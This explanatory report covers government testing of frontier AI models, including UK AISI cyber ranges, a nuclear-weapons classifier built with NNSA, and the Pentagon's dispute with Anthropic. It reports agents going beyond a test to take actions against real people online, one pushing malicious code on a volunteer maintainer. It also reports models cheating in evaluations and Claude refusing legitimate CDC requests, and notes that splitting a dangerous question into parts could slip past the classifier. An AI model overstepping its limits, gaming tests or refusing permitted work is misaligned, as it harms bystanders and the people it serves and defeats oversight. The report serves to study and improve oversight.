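Anthropic then supplied a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* gave the institute's first result for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10.

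There were two versions, which confused outside comparisons. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* was a fair headline for the earlier version. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that the selected organisations had received the stronger one. The institute's first figures therefore understated the cyber capabilities of the version in use.

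| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The intervals in the last column follow from the counts alone. Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of finishing the range, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of exactly *k* completions in ten attempts is then

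P(k) = C(10, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick which *k* attempts succeed. If *p* were 6.7%, a model would manage three or more completions only 2.5% of the time. If *p* were 65.2%, it would manage three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. These two values are the ends of the 95% interval. Three completions in ten therefore fit a model that nearly always fails, and also one that succeeds almost two times in three.

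The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If both had the same true success rate, a gap of three or more completions would occur by chance about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). The newer version is probably better, since it also finished a range that the older version had not, but 6 completions against 3 is weak evidence alone. The zero for Opus 4.6 is no stronger as evidence, because a model that succeeds three times in ten will sometimes fail ten times in a row. The average number of steps is more informative, since it also records how far each failed attempt got.

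A single completion in ten attempts would show that the model can do this at all, which is the claim that matters most to a defender. An attacker can also try again, and even a 7% success rate gives about an even chance of at least one success in ten tries. In a real network, though, each failed try might alert somebody. The institute's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model started with access to the network. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered.

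### How fast the tests wear out

The institute tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. It rates each task in a set of short hacking problems by how long a human expert would need, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

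That last result is hard to quantify. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institute had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. But leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on general programming gave 4.2 months. Overall, there is decent evidence for a doubling time of several months, but only weak evidence that it has shortened again.

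The ranges are also becoming too easy for frontier models. In December 2026 the institute reported on "Zero Energy", its hardest range so far, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, says the range took five months to design, build and secure, and was solved the first time the institute used it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed it, the latter in just over five hours without human help. This network also lacked human defenders, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. The institute has said since April that it wants to add active defences to its ranges. Until it publishes results from defended ranges, its tests will be much better evidence of what models can do against neglected networks than against well-guarded ones.

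### The live-internet test of July 2026

In July 2026 the institute ran a routine comparison of two ranges. It tested seven models in 122 runs, with the developers' cyber filters switched off and the internet open so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 runs went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

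In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressed its volunteer maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to clean up what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

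The rates for the two models, about 21% and 3% of runs, need even more caution than the results from the ranges. Some agents found and reused material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent. Some instructions were also faulty and led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions, so these faults don't explain every case.

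A follow-up study in October tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that when researchers recreated the situation and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, it attacked just as often. In some cases it agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but accepted that the failures could extend beyond hacking tests.

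The incident also showed that testing can itself create risk, because testers give a model with reduced safeguards a difficult goal and let it run for hours. In July, this made the institute's set-up more dangerous to outsiders than the products on sale, and those outsiders had not agreed to take part. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the technical report listed the missing filters and the open internet among five possible causes, and acknowledged that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

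The institute described the test as a "controlled evaluation", but nobody had built a system to watch the agents as they worked. The agents' behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed unusual traffic through general network monitoring on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents never broke out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from the institute's other computers. They did not need to, because the institute had given them a way onto the internet.

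There had been warnings, including a study AISI published on 21 July that found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved. It already knew how to restrict network access, because it did so in its other evaluations.

The institute has since promised tighter network controls for its ranges, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. These changes will make the tests somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker has internet access, and may lower scores slightly. The loss seems bearable, since in September the institute studied the same kind of attack by GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation and found that the model carried it out more often than earlier OpenAI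 models had. The institute also deserves credit for publishing a detailed account of its own failure and for planning an outside review by METR. Still, a government body discovered, investigated and judged its own mistake before anyone else could examine it.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the government announced a second specialised body, the AI Biosecurity Lab. Its first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will use frontier models as scientific tools, but its initial tasks do not include testing them for danger. UK AISI continues to do that testing, and on 26 October it published research on how well developers can limit dangerous knowledge in biological models.

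A third of the AI Biosecurity Lab's headline funding of £300 million is public money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits can't pay for salaries or laboratory benches, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will contribute research and tools of unstated value.

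Who will control the lab is still unclear. The Cabinet Office calls it an independent nonprofit, which makes it legally different from UK AISI. It will have a scientific advisory committee from universities, industry and charities, but such committees don't usually run organisations. The announcement did not name a director or a board, or explain who would appoint them. Dstl and the public health and animal health agencies are partners in the wider national programme, but that doesn't mean they govern the lab. The companies have no stated seat or vote, but they would still have influence because a lab built around their models would struggle if they withdrew access. That influence matters less for vaccine research than it would for a body that evaluated the models.

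### Comparable bodies in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The government announcement they link to concerns an agreement to launch an international network, so the figure may reflect promises more than working laboratories. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI coordinates it, according to the technology news site DIGIT, and members met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare testing methods. Separately, Britain signed an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. Its partner in France since 2024 has been Inria, a national computer science institute. Shared methods help smaller countries, but they don't provide access to unreleased American models.

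China was not a founding member of the network. Its nearest counterpart to the member institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. The association links existing bodies, such as Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It began mainly as a voice for China in international discussions and had no testing laboratory of its own. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, holds the state's power over developers. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the regulator before offering the public a chatbot that could sway opinion. A Chinese company therefore can't decline review the way an American company can decline UK AISI's. But the reviews have concentrated on political and other forbidden content, so a model can pass even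 if it is very good at breaking into computer networks.

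## Nuclear weapons laboratories and AI developers

UK AISI can write its own hacking tests because most knowledge about hacking is public. But much of the knowledge about designing nuclear weapons is secret, and American law keeps it from the companies whose models might reveal it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear warheads and tries to stop others from acquiring their own. Its specialists know which questions a bomb-maker would need answered. In 2024 and 2025, they helped Anthropic build a classifier without passing weapons secrets to it. The classifier is a program that flags conversations about developing nuclear weapons.

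### Knowledge that is "born secret"

Government information usually becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule extends to private laboratories and even to a student working alone. Anyone who shares such information to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it that way, can go to prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to block the disclosure in advance.

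In 1979, the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had previously disclosed together, and a judge blocked publication. Language models are good at combining scattered facts, so Zhang and Henderson think a model that explained how to build a bomb would probably violate the Atomic Energy Act, even if it had learned only from public texts. They suggest that a developer who keeps the weights private might avoid a violation by filtering the model's answers. Openly released weights could themselves be secret if users can extract the information from them.

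One case is weak support for so broad a claim. The judge issued only a preliminary order, which doesn't bind other courts, and the government dropped the case later that year after similar material appeared elsewhere. But however a court would rule, a developer can't make up for its lack of classified information by hiring physicists to check its model's answers, because their correct conclusions may be secret too.

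### Building the classifier

NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, seven months before the government founded the taskforce that CAISI relies on for classified subjects. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff tried to get dangerous help from the model in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two sides did not disclose their findings.

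After a year of this, according to Anthropic, NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. The company's policy and safeguards teams then used it to build a real-time classifier, which works like an email spam filter.

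NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share its data to test the classifier. They used invented conversations. NNSA supplied example prompts, from which Anthropic generated hundreds of harmful and harmless test prompts to run through the classifier. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels and gave feedback. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

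Anthropic learned from NNSA's list what a suspicious conversation looks like, but not why each sign matters. NNSA would have had to leave out any question that would itself reveal something about warhead design, so the classifier may be weakest on some of the most sensitive questions, and Anthropic can't measure this gap.

### What the test measured

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that it passed the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign. The test set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

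The company didn't publish the number of harmless prompts, but the percentages imply it. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if *h* is the harmful share of the test,

0.052 · h = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038, which gives h ≈ 0.73.

About 27% of the prompts, or roughly 80 out of 300, were therefore harmless. The other 220 or so were harmful, and the classifier missed about 11 of them. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate for similar prompts could plausibly be between about 3% and 9%.

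The zero needs more care. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a harmless conversation with probability *p*. The chance that it flags none of *n* independent harmless prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 80 harmless prompts, the limit is about 3.7%. The table shows what such limits would mean for a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

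| Harmless prompts tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | False alarms per million harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | up to 37,000 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 100 |

The actual false-alarm rate may be far lower than 3.7%, but 80 prompts are too few to show it. The difference matters because real attempts to build a bomb are rare. If 100 out of a million nuclear conversations were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, it would also flag about 37,000 innocent conversations, so only one flag in 390 would be right. At a rate of 0.01%, about half the flags would be right. These figures apply to conversations that resemble the test prompts. Requests for recipes or holiday plans would presumably set off far fewer false alarms.

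Anthropic's experience with real users confirms that the false-alarm rate isn't zero. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. This two-stage design makes false alarms much easier to handle, because a program can read 37,000 conversations and human reviewers hardly could. Anthropic didn't say how many real conversations were flagged or cleared, so outsiders can't calculate how well the two stages work together.

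Anthropic initially ran the classifier on only an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic. If the share were a tenth, the classifier would catch fewer than one in ten harmful conversations, however well it scored in tests. It did catch some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running, but they were using deliberately concerning prompts. Anthropic also concedes that its synthetic data consisted of clear examples. Someone who split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts would be harder to catch, and the published figures don't measure how often the classifier would detect this.

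### The laboratories as customers

NNSA also oversees three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. All three are FFRDCs and use developers' models in their own research.

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. By August its o3 model was running there, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the machine had moved to a classified network, where researchers from all three nuclear weapons laboratories share it. NNSA (2025) also announced the deployment. Venado is used to study how plutonium ages, among other things, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*. The United States has not test-exploded a warhead since 1992, so it depends on such research to know whether old ones still work.

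Unlike the American models in CAISI's published tests, the OpenAI model at Los Alamos National Laboratory runs on its user's own processors, so OpenAI had to entrust the laboratory with the weights. Scientists there can ask the model secret questions without sending them to a commercial service. The relationship is scientific as well as commercial, since the laboratory had already worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing how well the o1 model reasons.

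Anthropic has a similar presence at Livermore, which is expanding its use of Claude for Enterprise, the company's product for large organisations, according to *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore*, a summary on the news aggregator Briefly. Anthropic has also joined the Genesis Mission, which aims to combine frontier AI with the supercomputers and experimental data of all 17 national laboratories. Much of this science is unrelated to warheads. The Department of Energy's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) credits Livermore's researchers and their partners with using supercomputing and AI to develop a promising cancer drug candidate.

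The laboratories can also offer developers good new training data, which developers are running short of and most customers can't provide. The laboratories hold decades of scientific records and can produce more data by simulating nuclear reactions or the decay of materials. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, includes this in its case for the partnerships. Congress has given the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on AI models for science.

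A laboratory that relies on a company's model can lose it for reasons unrelated to the laboratory's research. In February 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites an NNSA spokesperson who said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's products. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reports that federally funded laboratories were unsure whether they could keep using the model, and that compliance teams were freezing new deployments in the meantime. Anthropic's classifier is less exposed to such a dispute, because it runs on the company's own service and the company already has the indicators. But without NNSA, Anthropic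 would have nobody with classified knowledge to check a revised version.

### Security of the partnerships

CSIS worries most that the partnerships give attackers more ways in. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on networks cut off from the internet, which are hard to attack, though not immune. The surrounding systems for preparing data, training models and working with outside partners are less protected. A spy who finds the laboratory too difficult can go after a company or university that holds the same data. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has already used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts in this way against other targets. The proposed American Science Cloud, which would share laboratory data across government, industry and universities, would add possible entry points.

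CSIS also suggests that if a foreign agency broke into a shared system to steal a developer's model, American officials might mistake the intrusion for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal. They might then respond much more forcefully than they would to ordinary commercial theft. CSIS thinks this prospect could deter some attackers, but it could also turn a theft into a crisis. This concern is more speculative than the one about weak partners, and CSIS cites no such incident.

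The paper's proposals mostly concern the partners. It recommends that Congress renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share threat information and was then about to expire. It also recommends designating frontier developers as critical infrastructure, which would bring them more federal intelligence and faster help after a breach. Members of the American Science Cloud would have to pass strict approval and identity checks, and the most sensitive data would never leave the laboratories.

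That last measure would probably help most, since nobody can steal data from a partner that never received it, but it would also make the partnerships less attractive to developers. The Department of Energy's report offers some reassurance about the laboratories themselves. It says Livermore's cybersecurity programme was rated "exceeded expectations" following a self-assessment, but that rating covers the laboratory's own defences, and CSIS is more concerned about everyone connected to it.

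### AI Forge

Universities have expertise too, but they usually lack developers' computing power and the agencies' knowledge of what the military needs. In 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, announced AI Forge, a programme to bring universities, developers and government agencies together. The two agencies are working closely with CAISI. According to NSF, the programme is for national security problems that companies tend to neglect because they have no immediate commercial use.

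The organisers brought together frontier developers and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, who agreed on 15 research challenges in three areas. Interpretability means making a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to its users. Control means producing evidence that a model stays within set bounds and that people can audit it. Adversarial robustness means that a model keeps working properly when an intelligent opponent attacks it.

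University teams will propose and lead the projects. A forum of universities, companies and agencies will fund and guide them, and give researchers access to frontier models and large-scale computing. A nonprofit was due to start running the forum in summer 2026.

As with the nuclear indicators, officials have turned needs they can't fully describe into a list that outsiders can work from. The exchange should be easier here because a method for understanding or controlling a model needn't contain any weapons secrets. Pace may be a harder problem, since the organisers plan to revise the challenges every six months and a doctoral project typically takes several years. The plan also depends on developers giving academics enough computing power and model access, and NSF's announcement named no company that had promised either.

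### Biology and hacking

Anthropic presents the nuclear classifier as a model for other areas of national security. The same method should work wherever an agency knows something that a developer can't, such as a military laboratory's unpublished findings on chemical weapons. Developers depend less on the state in most of biology and computer security, because they can hire virologists and hackers, have independent experts check their classifiers, and read the published research, though attackers can read it too. Universities and companies can also contribute openly, as they are doing in Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab.

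A missed conversation also matters less in the nuclear case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), which draws on workshops with nuclear security experts, identifies access to nuclear material as the main obstacle for an attacker. The experts were most worried about sabotage of nuclear sites and theft of usable amounts of material, such as two kilograms of plutonium. An attacker who gets a dangerous answer past the classifier still has to get through fences, guards and alarms to reach that material, whereas a hacker can use working attack code from a model at once. Biology lies in between, since making a pathogen takes skill and equipment, but the ingredients are generally easier to obtain than plutonium. The same 5% miss rate would therefore be more worrying for biology or hacking.

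The physical barriers also make it unclear how much a nuclear classifier adds. Zhang and Henderson note that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may be a better focus than testing what models can do. Its experts feared that a model could piece together a site's layout, suppliers and weak points from public documents. A classifier built to detect weapons development might not flag questions about these details. Detailed design help would be most valuable to a government that already has the nuclear material, but such a government could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where Anthropic's classifier couldn't monitor it.

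False alarms would be a bigger problem in computer security. Anthropic says that nuclear conversations are rare, so even a fairly high false-alarm rate affects few users. Programmers use these models all day, and someone testing a company's defences may ask for the same exploit as a criminal. Stated intent is a poor way to tell them apart, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggested. A list of warning signs would also go out of date faster. NNSA's indicators could remain useful for years because the physics of a warhead barely changes. Hackers change their methods constantly, so an agency would have to keep sending the developer new indicators.

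## The Pentagon's contracts and its dispute with Anthropic

NNSA helped Anthropic restrict what Claude would tell people about nuclear weapons, but the Pentagon, a much bigger customer, wanted the company to lift restrictions. By early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about only two uses of Claude, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but neither would give way. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether it could do so.

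### What the Pentagon buys

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the Pentagon pays only for what it orders, so the combined $800 million is a ceiling. An official would not say whether the office had ordered anything yet.

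The official said the contracts would draw on the companies' "technology and talent" to build workflows for AI agents. The Pentagon was therefore buying engineers' time as well as access to models. It also gets adapted models, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public description of Claude Gov. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts both sides agreed on.

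American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect harmful conversations as they happen and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the monitoring program only records a risk score, which Anthropic can't see, and can't interfere with the model. The usage policy is also looser, permitting offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The remaining limits are contractual, and Anthropic wouldn't know if the Pentagon broke them, because it can't see what users type.

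Anthropic does not give the Pentagon the weights of its models. "We do not share our model weights," a company official told DefenseScoop. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the government could do far more with the weights than with access to the models alone.

Anthropic also has little control over Claude once it is on a Pentagon system. The company can't open, alter or shut down the model, and the model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before approving it. The Pentagon therefore depends on Anthropic for the next version of Claude but can keep running the current one without the company's help.

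In spring 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their models on classified networks. Anthropic had been well placed for this work, having obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Claude already ran on some of the Pentagon's classified systems, but by the time of these agreements the Pentagon was removing it.

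### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 2025 to March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

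A better model could resolve one of Amodei's two objections but would strengthen the other. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, given the harm a mistake could do. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly about the law, which he thought Congress had written before AI made such surveillance practical. Agencies can, for example, buy location records from data brokers, and a model could combine these with other records into a profile of almost anyone.

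The Pentagon hardened its position on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Around this time, an Anthropic executive spoke to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about Claude's part in a military operation. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, Anthropic put into the court record media reports identifying the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

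This remark became important in court, although accounts of it differ. Michael wrote that Anthropic had questioned a use that its contract clearly permitted. The appeals court that later sided with the Pentagon said the two sides disagreed over whether the contract barred the use, and that this left officials unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin found that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Both sides agree that Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The remark is decent evidence that the contract's limits could cause confusion during an operation, but nothing indicates that Anthropic tried to stop one.

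Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as too dangerous to use with forcing Anthropic to supply it for national defence.

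Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced the government-wide ban in a social media post. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused Anthropic, in a post of his own, of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred any company that worked with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, a restriction that would have covered even a cloud company's wholly civilian business with it.

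On 2 March, Michael signed the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letters the next day. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had ever received such a designation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

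That four-page memorandum contains the government's case. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also claimed that the company had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. In a later declaration he traced this claim to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Finally, he complained that Anthropic had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" during negotiations.

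During the litigation, the government dropped the first argument, that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports, citing Anthropic's court filing, that the Pentagon instead said its true concern was that Anthropic might secretly train a restriction into a future model before delivery and that the Pentagon's tests might miss it. This concern is more plausible, since hidden behaviour is a real problem in AI research. But it applies to any developer's model, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. The difference, in the government's view, was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic.

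Agencies obeyed the president at once. NNSA, which had checked Anthropic's nuclear classifier the year before, told its teams to pause work that used the company's models and issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 if they remained fully in force. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, so nearly all of the estimated loss would have come from other customers.

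The government described the measures much more narrowly in court than Hegseth had in his post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, Justice Department lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. One of the designations did not stop them from using it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon system. Amodei said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected.

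### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress assigned challenges under each law to a different court. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic therefore had to sue twice, which it did on 9 March. The San Francisco case challenged the president's ban, Hegseth's post and the designation under Section 3252, a Pentagon purchasing law. The Washington case challenged only the designation under Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

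| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest act listed | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Products covered | Technology for national security systems | Information technology bought by any agency |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of appeals, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Interim ruling | Blocked, 26 March 2026 | Left in force, 8 April 2026 |
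| Ruling on the merits | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The interim rulings differed partly because the judges gave different weight to the war with Iran, which began soon after the negotiations collapsed. The D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation, though they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer lasting financial harm. They weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They had yet to decide whether the designation was lawful.

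In August, Lin ruled on the other designation at the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Her evidence came largely from the officials themselves. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons for distrusting it. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the private negotiations became news. Anthropic's two limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon had cleared the company for secret work and praised its product.

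She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, that the government should have heard from the company before acting, and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The law let him exclude a supplier only if milder measures were not reasonably available, and nothing in the record showed which ones he had considered. She struck down the designation and blocked the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She noted that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

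A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite conclusion on Section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the law's definition of a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this counts as manipulation even though the company does it openly and with what he called "noble intentions". The test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him.

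Katsas had some evidence that trained refusals got in the way of government work. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that refusals can obstruct legitimate work, but it is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had adapted for national security users.

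Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). In a related criticism, Kevin Frazier argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different sort of threat.

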